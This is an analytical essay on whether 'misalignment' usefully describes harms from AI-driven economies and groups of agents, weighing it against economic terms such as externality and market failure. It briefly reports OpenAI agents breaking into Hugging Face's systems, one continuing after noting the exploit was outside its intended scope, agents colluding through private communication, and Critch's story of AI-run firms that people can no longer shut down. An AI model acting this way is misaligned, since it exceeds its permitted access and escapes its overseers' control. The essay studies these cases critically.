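O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply the word to a whole economy. They belong to the *post-growth* school, which wants rich countries to put wellbeing, equity and the environment ahead of growth in output. They argue that companies competing for profit and speed decide what AI gets built, so AI will reflect the aims of the economy around it. If that economy doesn't serve people, they argue, better technical control over AI won't change that.

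They divide the problem into five parts: the rapid growth of AI capabilities, an ideology of unrestrained technological development, damage to the environment, inequality and unemployment, and the loss of meaning when machines do people's work. To study the last of these, they compared 417 occupations. In data from 2013, the jobs easiest to automate were also less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, the pattern weakens or reverses, because language models can now take over tasks from teachers and therapists.

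In some respects this is a careful use of the word. The target, a set of minimum social standards and environmental limits known together as the Doughnut, is public and measurable, and humanity currently exceeds seven of the nine environmental limits. The label also leads to a design idea called *satisficing*, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. O'Neill and colleagues recommend it both for economies and for AI systems, which behave strangely when they maximize a single quantity. Their other remedies, such as Pigouvian taxes and caps on energy use, come from ordinary economics, and they themselves describe AI as a field full of externalities and collective action problems.

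The word "misalignment" is stretched too far when the argument moves from the economy to the AI itself. O'Neill and colleagues warn that building general AI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". But developers train models on things like user ratings and completed tasks, and an economy's tendency to grow is not a training signal. Companies may well choose training goals that sell, and this could have bad effects, but that is a different and weaker claim. The loss of meaning is also a different kind of problem, because a therapist can lose her vocation to an AI that does exactly what her clients ask. O'Neill and colleagues' own summary of policies lists "the alignment problem" as one of eight challenges, next to inequality and the arms race between companies, which suggests that they still need the narrow sense of the term.

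Their term seems to cover almost any harm from AI in today's economies. It would exclude a disaster in an economy that had given up growth, where they predict much lower risks. Nobody can check that prediction yet, because no such economy is building advanced AI.

### A traffic jam and a business owner

The forum post *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits “misalignment”* tests the word "misalignment" on an imaginary incident. A company releases four changes to its navigation app, which now prefers routes with fewer turns, accounts for collisions reported on social media, steers drivers more firmly away from expected congestion and shows fewer alternative routes. Tests on historical and simulated traffic look good, and most users like each change.

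One icy day, seven collisions happen within half an hour on a road out of a ski resort. The best alternative is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app has a check that limits diversions to the capacity of the new road, but it applies the limit to each collision separately, so the seven collisions together send up to 2,800 vehicles an hour toward the county road. The road has no phone reception, so the app doesn't detect the jam and keeps sending cars. After two hours, 5,000 vehicles have gone that way, the jam is 14 miles long, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

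The software was misaligned in the sense of task reliability. The company had set the capacity limit before the jam, so the target meets Großmann's condition, and the app missed it. The software was clearly not misaligned in the sense of takeover avoidance. In either sense, the engineers learn nothing from "misaligned" that they wouldn't learn from "bug", and the repair is to count diversions per road. "Externality" doesn't help them much either, because a single company wanted all its users to get home.

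The case would be different if the seven diversions came from seven competing apps, each with a correct count of its own traffic. Every company's check would then work as designed, but no company could prevent the jam alone. It would make sense to say that the group failed although no member did, whatever one calls that. The post instead asks whether the company had a poor "alignment posture" toward its software, which stretches the word to cover ordinary quality control.

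*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, tells a story in which the AI has aims of its own. Bob can buy an AI that plans strategy for his business, and it will determine whether the business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone buys one, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as people who expect a climate catastrophe still drive gasoline vehicles. In the end, the AIs spend all the resources of the universe on keeping certain twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

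People usually sort AI disasters into misuse, where people wanted the bad result; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its makers didn't; and accident, where it happened through error. Bob's case has elements of all three. He preferred this future to one where his business did worse, the future satisfies the AI's values, and leaving the decision to Bob may have been a mistake by legislators or the technology's makers. Grace argues that the outcome required both Bob's choice and the AI's odd values, so attributing it to one party makes little sense. She expects this to be a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

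Economists would recognize the harm Bob does to people who aren't born yet and can't bargain with him. They would also need to model the AI's own aims, since an AI without any would not have collected the resources. Just calling the AI "misaligned" loses this detail. It is more accurate to say that the AI is aligned with Bob for his lifetime and misaligned with the people who will live three centuries later.

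### Who is responsible

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw this mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to such terms. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behavior, and neglect the environment the company designed and its managers' decisions, may end up building the company's defense for it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the same complaint about a brief from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.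 In their view, the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery requiring computational fixes, and sidelined the well-tested remedy of corporate liability.

The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk) makes a similar argument about the word "accident". It holds that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. It favors the term "structural" risk, as with climate change, where many people each accept some danger to others for their own gain.

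Several commenters disputed this. People often blame each other for accidents, and the commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned much blame. One commenter thought "structural" was worse because it suggests that no person or organization did anything wrong. But another pointed out that road-safety specialists are giving up "accident" for the same reason the author gave. Both sides were guessing how readers react to a word. An experiment could settle the question by giving people the same incident report under different labels and asking whom they blame.

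Diagnosing a failure is separate from assigning blame for it. An inspector can find that a wing failed from metal fatigue, and a court can still hold the airline liable for skipping inspections. In the Hugging Face case, the models' behavior needs explaining. Großmann quotes an agent that wrote "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and decided to continue because other agents were doing it. That doesn't excuse the company that gave the agents the opportunity. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that the label influences which remedy people favor, since a panel that sees an alignment failure will tend to recommend alignment research.

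The danger is greater for groups. By definition, system-level misalignment can occur when no single AI system is at fault, which makes it easy to assume that no person is at fault either. But in the layoff model, each of the seven firms chooses how much to automate. As a safeguard, Großmann proposes that those who deploy AI agents, enable their actions or supply them with resources should remain identifiable and accountable.

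### What a disciplined use requires

Defenders of the broad use of the term can answer most of these objections with Sartori's own rules, if they state three things before they look at the results.

People who call a system misaligned need to name the unit, which might be one model, a team of agents or every firm in a sector that uses AI. They also need to name a target and whose interests it represents, as LaCroix does when he says the real question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Finally, they need to compare the group's results with what a well-aligned group would have achieved. In Anthropic's job queue, only a tiny fraction of the requests got a job accepted, but if the system had no room for more jobs in that time, the agents wasted requests and lost no work. Without such a comparison, nobody could find that a group was *not* misaligned.

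The table compares current uses of the word with these conditions. It covers several studies of groups of agents that Großmann reviews, along with three broader uses. Besides the work of Shen and colleagues, Großmann describes De Marzo and colleagues (2026), who found that conformity can push a population of agents toward the opposite of their default opinion. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared goal and found that private communication could lead them to work against it. Bajaj and colleagues (2026) found that changing the order in which agents interact substantially changed the group's decisions, even with the same models and prompts.

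| Use | Unit | Target | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Team of agents | Developer's published rules | One agent on the same model |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Population of agents | Each agent's default opinion | Agents without pressure to conform |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Group of agents | The shared goal | Agents without private communication |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Group of agents | The finding doesn't need one | A different order |
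| Pierucci and colleagues | Group of agents | No collusion | The same agents in isolation |
| O'Neill and colleagues | A growth economy | Social and environmental limits | A post-growth economy, so far imaginary |
| LaCroix | A person who delegates to an AI | Left open for each case | Left open |

Four of the seven supply all three elements. Seven uses can't represent a whole field, but the division is plausible, because researchers who run experiments have to choose a measure and a baseline before they start, whereas someone writing about a whole economy can put this off. Großmann notes that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they don't show aligned agents in a misaligned group.

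Defining system-level misalignment as a tendency toward outcomes against human interests leaves two of these blanks open, namely which interests count and what to compare the outcome with. For the layoff model, the target could be the combined welfare of owners and workers, and the comparison could be the 35 percent of tasks that a single owner would automate. The claim that the seven firms are misaligned would then be precise, and it could turn out to be false. But both the target and the comparison would come from the economists' model.

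## The view that a separate concept is needed

Supporters of the term can accept that "misalignment" adds nothing to the layoff model, because the model assumes conditions that they expect AI to change. In the model, seven firms sell to people who live on wages, and a government is ready to collect the tax.

Proponents of a separate concept make three claims that the word "externality" doesn't obviously cover. The first is that some harmful tendencies persist whichever firms or AI systems take part. The second is that people lose the position that gave institutions a reason to serve them, which is a different problem from a harm that prices don't reflect. The third is that the harm spreads from markets into politics and culture, which people would normally use to correct it.

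### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gave the first claim a name. A *robust agent-agnostic process* involves many agents and tends to reach the same end whichever of them carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going.

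Critch's main example is a story in which several software firms start selling AI assistants that analyze a company's cash flow and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and increasingly trade with one another. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robot-run factories eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company develops an AI engineer that can improve the management software, and within a few years most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

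At first people benefit, because goods become plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators without a paper trail. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. The law is little help, because competition policy is meant to prevent harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies go on producing until they have used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

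Critch then retells the story with different main actors. In one version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries either give way or lose importance. In a fast version, which starts with programs that broker deals in a new digital currency, the decisive steps take about a year. People die out in every version, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. This pressure works as a control loop that removes slow producers, including human ones, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature no matter which window let in the cold air.

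The idea also applies outside markets. If two countries each threaten to annihilate the other in response to an attack, a false alarm can start a war whether software or a human officer monitors for attacks. Better sensors would make a false alarm less likely, but the mutual threat would remain.

One could also explain the Production Web by listing what each company did. Critch thinks the two explanations are compatible, like those of chemistry and biology, but suggest different remedies. Someone focusing on the agents would give every AI a strong preference against pushing people aside, while someone focusing on the process would try to ease the competition. He thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary.

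The stories can't show that such a process exists. Critch changes who automates first, but in every version competition stays intense and governments fall behind, and he chose the endings himself. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine already find the market forces behind them realistic. They may, but their impressions are weak evidence about what would happen. Christiano also doubts that AI systems that really served their owners would behave as they do in the stories.

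### Equilibrium and selection

An economist would call the final outcome an equilibrium. If no participant gains by changing course alone, replacing one profit-seeking manager with another makes no difference. Some supporters of the thesis also use the term. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 paper, describes an equilibrium in which people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer hold power.

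Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, also use economic terms to argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They imagine three competing AI reservation services that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Every system does well on its own objective, but hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in supposedly full restaurants. Trivedi and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches a good equilibrium instead of a bad one.

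Critch himself describes preventing harmful processes as a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested choices lead to good results. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and commented as tkgilbert, recommends looking at the structure of the whole market, where most economists would also start, for example at whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators.

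But an equilibrium may not last if one participant wants something different. Suppose someone who cares about workers buys one of the seven firms in the layoff model and refuses to automate anything. The other six automate as much as before. Her firm loses sales and saves nothing, while each rival's gain per original job rises from 1.6 to 4.9. The model doesn't cover what happens next, because it has only one period and no firm goes bankrupt. In Critch's story, her investors would leave or a rival would take her customers, and automation would resume. Economists can model that too, by having competition select the most profitable firms whatever their owners want. The first claim therefore combines equilibrium and selection, two ideas that economists already have.

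The remaining argument for a separate concept is that it suggests a useful test. To find out whether a tendency belongs to a group, researchers can replace its members one at a time, with a different AI model or an owner who has different goals, and see whether the group returns to the same result. If one misaligned member caused the trouble, the trouble should stop when that member is replaced. A good economic model would predict the result of this test, but calling the outcome an equilibrium doesn't prompt anyone to run it. Researchers can run the test on groups of AI agents, but hardly on a whole economy.

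Großmann argues more broadly that a group can produce a bad result even if every agent in it is replaced with an aligned one. "Alignment does not compose," he writes, meaning that a guarantee about each AI is not a guarantee about the group. A guarantee about the group can also fail once the group interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives, so alignment has to be established again at each level of organization.

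For markets, the first welfare theorem already gives economists a more exact version of this claim. But the theorem is about trade and doesn't predict whether a team of honest agents will tell the truth. That wider question remains open, although Großmann doesn't think a theory of group alignment would settle it. He expects the same problem to reappear one level up, and recommends continuous monitoring of how AI affects society.

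### Institutions that served people because they needed them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the second claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether an AI or a society, satisfies what people want. By this measure they consider today's economies, states and cultures fairly well aligned, but call that alignment "neither automatic nor inherent". Part of it comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and the rest from these systems' dependence on human labor and thought. People easily overlook this second source because no society has ever been without it.

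Wages are the main link between the economy and what people want. About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. People can buy what they want because employers pay them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, businesses stop paying people and have less reason to produce what people want. AI systems also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers.

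Expectations can speed this up. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting may not train as an accountant, which leaves firms with fewer accountants to hire and more reason to use AI. Lost skills can also make the change hard to reverse. Trivedi and colleagues imagine junior radiologists who learn from scans annotated by AI, while senior radiologists get out of practice. Both groups become worse at catching the errors the AI misses, and the AI then learns from their confirmations.

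People might stay well off for a long time through shares or public support while having less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Whether economists would call such an economy efficient is a separate question.

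Drawing on evolutionary theory, Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has depended on people because ideas needed them to spread. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others, which roughly limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because these systems pass it on easily, even if it harms the people it reaches.

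Proponents cite as an early example "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in training data. Models from other companies can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This only partly supports the argument, because people did most of the spreading, out of fascination with Sydney.

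States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. A country that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A ruler also has to consider that soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI could make states less dependent on people in all of these roles. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace much of the police and army, and software could draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to follow without AI's help.

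### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists and economists already study *rentier states*, whose governments depend on income such as oil revenue rather than on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues explain that citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. The title of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) draws the comparison with AI by echoing the "resource curse" said to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to taxation. It argues that governments that tax AI instead of workers will lose their incentive to look after citizens, so they should pass laws to share the proceeds before that happens.

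The same paper says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of their oil money on public services and jobs while giving citizens little political power. These two countries fit the disempowerment thesis better than poor ones do, because people there can live fairly well and still have little influence. More hopeful writers point to Norway, which remained a democracy after finding oil, and credit its strong institutions. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway differs from a country like the Congo in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference.

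The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect. Oil states may not need their citizens' taxes, but they still need people to protect the rulers and run the ministries, whereas a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

| What the government needs | State that taxes workers | Oil state | State that relies on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly from people's work | Mostly from oil | Mostly from AI profits |
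| Soldiers and police | People | People | Mostly machines |
| Officials and judges | People | People | Mostly machines |

The comparison with oil states may also mislead, because an oil state has plenty of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates that automation would strain most European budgets. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, but more of the income goes to lightly taxed capital. Automating more public services then tightens budgets in all but two EU countries.

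Profits from AI are also easier to move abroad than an oil field. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign company can charge its local customers a license fee and book the profit abroad. A tax on robots is easy to collect because the robots stay where they work, but it misses that profit. A government in this position still wouldn't need its workers but would need the cooperation of a few AI companies, which might leave citizens with even less influence than in an oil state.

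Replacing people with AI could also weaken governments. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states rule largely by threat, which doesn't work on software. They would also face growing numbers of unemployed citizens with good reason to be angry. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect AI surveillance to stop unrest before it grows. Both predictions are about states that don't exist yet.

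An economist could accurately call the loss of a government's dependence on its citizens an externality. A soldier who might refuse an unjust order protects every citizen, and a government that replaces her with a drone removes that protection without compensating anyone. The usual remedy for an externality is a tax, which doesn't fit here because the government that would have to tax the drones is the one that gains from them. A basic income has a similar weakness. It replaces lost wages, but people who live on it have no work to withhold in a strike, and a government that no longer needs them can cut the payments.

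The theory of externalities therefore does not undermine the claim that people lose leverage as well as income. Compared with research on rentier states, the claim is new mainly in scale. No state has yet been able to do without its people's taxes, soldiers and officials all at once, so no historical case can test the prediction.

### From markets into politics and culture

When a market harms people, they usually turn to the state or to public opinion for help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may fail, partly because influence can pass from one sphere to another, for good or ill. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both governments and public attitudes. Another reason is that the incentives to hand things over to AI operate in every sphere at once. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states race one another, and people who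 love their AI companions try to remove the stigma around such relationships.

An attempted fix can also move the problem elsewhere, which they call shifting the burden. If the state taxes AI and supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state polices AI-generated culture, it gains power over what citizens read and hear. Citizens could demand more direct control over the state, but that would leave it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

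Political economists also already study how harm spreads from markets into politics, through lobbying, campaign money and *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to restrain it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) questions on sociological grounds whether the harm would keep spreading. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse. The society they describe slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies produce protest movements, conflicts and reversals. People also act on what they expect, so even before AI is able to displace anyone, fear of being displaced could cause an upheaval that Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

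This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. But their example of tobacco partly supports the criticism. After decades of industry lobbying, many governments restricted cigarette advertising, and smoking lost much of its appeal. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voters, jurors and doctors still mattered at the time. The disagreement is then about whether people would resist while they still had the power to succeed.

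The strength of the links between spheres also matters. Suppose that people lose 10 points of economic influence, that each point lost in the economy takes away half a point in politics, and that each point lost in politics takes away another half point in the economy. The losses reinforce each other, but each round is smaller than the last, and the totals level off at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each lost point took away a full point in the other sphere, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the links exist, but they don't estimate their strength. Without an estimate, mutual reinforcement doesn't prove that the decline would be irreversible.

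The third claim holds only as a point about remedies. A Pigouvian tax requires a government that is willing to set it at the right level. In the layoff model, firms cannot influence whether they have to pay the tax. If real firms spent part of their savings from automation on lobbying, the tax could become harder to pass as the harm grew. Economists who study regulatory capture would expect this, but a model of one market leaves it out, and someone who calls the layoffs an externality may not think to look for it.

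### Aligning institutions together with AI

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which would study how people can keep their influence in a civilization of humans and AI systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more definite goal, the "robust co-alignment of AI systems and institutions with what people value". The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments.

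Proponents of a separate concept think much of the trouble arises because information about what users want is lost as it passes from users to companies and markets. For example, a user may want meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each level may do well by its own measure, but none of these measures shows whether the user found meaningful connection.

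Edelman and colleagues extend this criticism to economics. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but choices reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as values. By this method, someone who scrolls for three hours appears to have wanted to. If the criticism is right, a market could price every effect on third parties and still serve people badly, because prices would reflect people's choices rather than their values. Written instructions to an AI are weak in a different way because they can be ambiguous. A model told to be "helpful" to a student with a take-home exam could give her the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts.

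Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which record what people care about in a structured form, often with the reasons behind it. In one project they describe, an AI interviewer asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some first gave a verdict, such as that she shouldn't do it because of the Bible. When the interviewer asked them to reflect on what mattered in the choice, they mentioned things like a chance for her to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

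Economists know that choices can mislead, and some of them exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such correction requires a judgment about what is good for people, which the theory of preferences can't supply. Korinek and Balwit's social welfare function requires the same kind of judgment. Welfare economics is therefore compatible with the idea that institutions can fail by measuring the wrong thing, but the terms "externality" and "missing price" don't express that idea.

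For markets, Edelman and colleagues propose intermediaries to bargain for thousands of users. An intermediary might pay an AI company according to how much its users' lives had improved, judged by the users' own standards, instead of for subscriptions or time spent. They also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that does nothing for people or exploits them. For governments, they propose AI representatives that could negotiate as fast as AI companies, using a detailed record of what citizens value and giving reasons that citizens could check.

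The argument for the intermediaries is itself economic. Individual customers can't easily measure such benefits or bargain with a large supplier, which Edelman and colleagues call market failures. Their proposal also faces the problem that Holmström and Milgrom found with paying teachers by test scores. A company paid by a measure of flourishing has a reason to raise the score in the cheapest way. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions. The intermediaries would have bargaining power only while their customers had money to spend, so they couldn't replace the influence that people lose when nobody needs their work.

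## Outcomes that are efficient and still bad for people

The layoff model described a market failure in the strict sense, because owners and workers would all have done better with less automation. A Pareto-efficient economy in which AI had taken most people's livelihoods would be harder to classify. It would not strictly be a market failure, but it would fit the definition of system-level misalignment, because mass poverty is plainly against human interests. Whether "market failure" can replace "misalignment" therefore depends partly on whether such an economy is possible.

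### Starvation in a perfect market

Welfare economists usually exclude the worst outcomes by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves her worse off, everyone also survives in a market. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that very few people could live without selling their labor or skills, and work out what happens to the theory without the assumption. (A Walrasian equilibrium is a competitive outcome in which prices balance supply and demand.) They revised the paper for a volume in honor of Amartya Sen, an economist known for arguing that people can starve because they can't afford food, even when there is enough of it.

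The main example is a farming economy. Suppose it takes one unit of land and one unit of labor to grow one unit of food. There are 100 people, and each can do two units of labor and needs one unit of food to live. Fifty of them own land, averaging three units each, and the other fifty own none. The 150 units of land can produce 150 units of food, enough to give everyone 1.5.

Farming all the land takes 150 units of labor, but 100 people can supply 200. As long as everyone is alive and looking for work, someone will always accept a lower wage, so the wage falls until it reaches half a unit of food per unit of labor. At that wage, a landless person who works full time earns exactly the one unit she needs. At any lower wage, no landless person could survive, and the landowners could supply only 100 of the 150 units of labor. The farms therefore employ 75 people, the 50 landowners and 25 of the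 landless. The other 25 would work for the same pay but find no job and starve.

Half of the food goes to wages and half to rent. The average landowner earns 1 unit from her work and 1.5 in rent, so she eats 2.5. The 25 landless workers eat 1 unit each. Together these 75 people eat all 150 units.

The outcome is efficient because all the land is in use and more workers would not increase the harvest, so feeding the 25 would mean taking food from people who now eat it. There is no pollution, monopoly or hidden information. Coles and Hammond conclude that deaths like these "cannot possibly be market failures in any normal sense". Yet everyone would survive if the average landowner gave up just half a unit of her 2.5.

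They also examine several remedies, which have the following effects here.

| Policy | People who starve | Food for each survivor who began without land | Food for the average original landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Equal shares of land | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tax of two thirds on rent, paid out equally | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same tax, spent on food for everyone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Food subsidy paid for by taxes on rent and wages | 25 | 1 | 2.5 |

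With equal shares of land, everyone can grow their own food. Under the rent tax, once everyone survives, there is more labor than the farms can use, so the wage drops to zero and rent takes up the whole price of food. Total rent is then 150, so a tax of two thirds raises 100, or one unit per person, while a tax on wages would raise nothing.

The food subsidy does not reduce starvation. Suppose the government pays half the price of food and funds this by taxing away half of all wages and rents. The price that farms receive doubles, and wages and rents before tax double with it. After tax, people have the same incomes and pay the same price for food as before, so the same number starve. Coles and Hammond note that this result depends on farms always combining one unit of land with one of labor. If farms could grow more food on the same land by hiring more people, the taxes could change how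 many they hired.

Landowners might also help voluntarily. But if they all care about the starving, each would prefer that the others pay, so together they give too little. The starvation is then inefficient, because a tax that made every landowner contribute could leave them all more satisfied. Starvation on this farm can therefore be efficient only if the landowners don't care enough to want such a tax.

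The model leaves out time, while real famines develop over months as crops fail, prices rise and people leave their villages. Coles and Hammond doubt that a more realistic model would change their conclusion about efficiency. There is little reason to expect it to, because their argument depends only on there being a fixed amount of food and some people with nothing to exchange for it.

### When AI does the work

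AI could put many people in the position of the landless. Suppose the landowners acquire machines that do 60 units of farm work at no cost. The machines and the landowners, who can do 100 units themselves, now supply more labor than the land needs. The wage falls to zero, all 50 landless people starve, and the average landowner eats 3 units instead of 2.5. The harvest hasn't changed, and the outcome is still efficient. Coles and Hammond describe a similar case without machines, in which people with enough land to feed themselves can also do all the farm work.

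The wage is also zero under the rent tax, but everyone lives. A zero wage is therefore deadly only for people who have no other claim on what the land produces.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) analyzes machines that can replace workers completely. In the short run, each added machine has a pecuniary effect, shifting income from workers to the owners of other things that production needs, such as buildings. In the long run, the result depends on whether people can make more of everything else that production needs. If they can, wages may not fall, even though workers' share of total income shrinks toward zero. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, its price rises, real wages fall, and the owners of the scarce resource receive the gains.

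How much this effect matters depends on the numbers. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labor, capital and land. In one version, with exponents chosen for illustration, output is proportional to labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1. If AI multiplies both labor and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed, output rises only about 500-fold, so output per worker and the wage both fall by about half. Technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss.

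Barnett thinks new technology may well keep human wages up for many years after AI can do every job. He expects this to end eventually because innovation has physical limits. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

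Barnett's argument about physical limits gives little support to either of his probabilities, since a limit that might take thousands of years to reach has almost no bearing on this century. He also describes a nearer danger, that AI workers could multiply much faster than factories, roads and railways, leaving too many workers for the available equipment. But AI could also speed up construction and research. His probabilities are best read as guesses, which is how he presents them.

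He is more convincing about *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle doesn't put a lower limit on wages, even if it means that humans will always have jobs, as many people believe. It would still hold if a full day's work paid only enough to buy a slice of bread.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a more hopeful account, in which AI can do all economically valuable work but people keep some of it. Restrepo argues that computing power will go first to "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it may not matter enough for growth. Wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power that could replace an hour of a hairdresser's work would earn 40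 elsewhere, she can charge up to about 40. If better software halves the computing power needed and the value of computing power stays the same, she can charge only 20. Her pay could be comfortable or miserable, but labor's share of all income approaches zero either way.

Barnett stresses that low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor, because they could live on dividends, public support or charity. But ownership is much more concentrated than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports values of 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If AI took over most work and nothing else changed, much of the population would resemble the landless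 farmers.

### The economists' reply

Economists can reply that they have never considered efficiency sufficient. Coles and Hammond, for example, call the Pareto criterion ethically inadequate unless people add judgments about income distribution or extreme poverty. They also prove that a version of the second welfare theorem still holds when some people may starve. In the farm example, this means the government can choose a division of the 150 units of food in which everyone lives, make the necessary transfers and leave the rest to the market.

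Economists can then choose among efficient outcomes with a social welfare function. A function that adds up food scores every policy in the table at 150, while a Rawlsian one ranks any policy under which nobody starves above the others. Korinek and Stiglitz favor a function that gives extra weight to the poor. Under such a function, a technology that enriches its owners by more than it costs workers can reduce social welfare when redistribution is too costly.

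They also have an argument for treating falling wages as a market failure. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would insure against a technology that made their labor worthless, and the winners would later pay the losers. No such market exists because nobody can buy insurance before birth, contracts about things that haven't been invented are hard to write, and AI companies know more than insurers about what is coming. The losses are therefore inefficient compared with a world of complete insurance, and redistribution provides some of the missing coverage.

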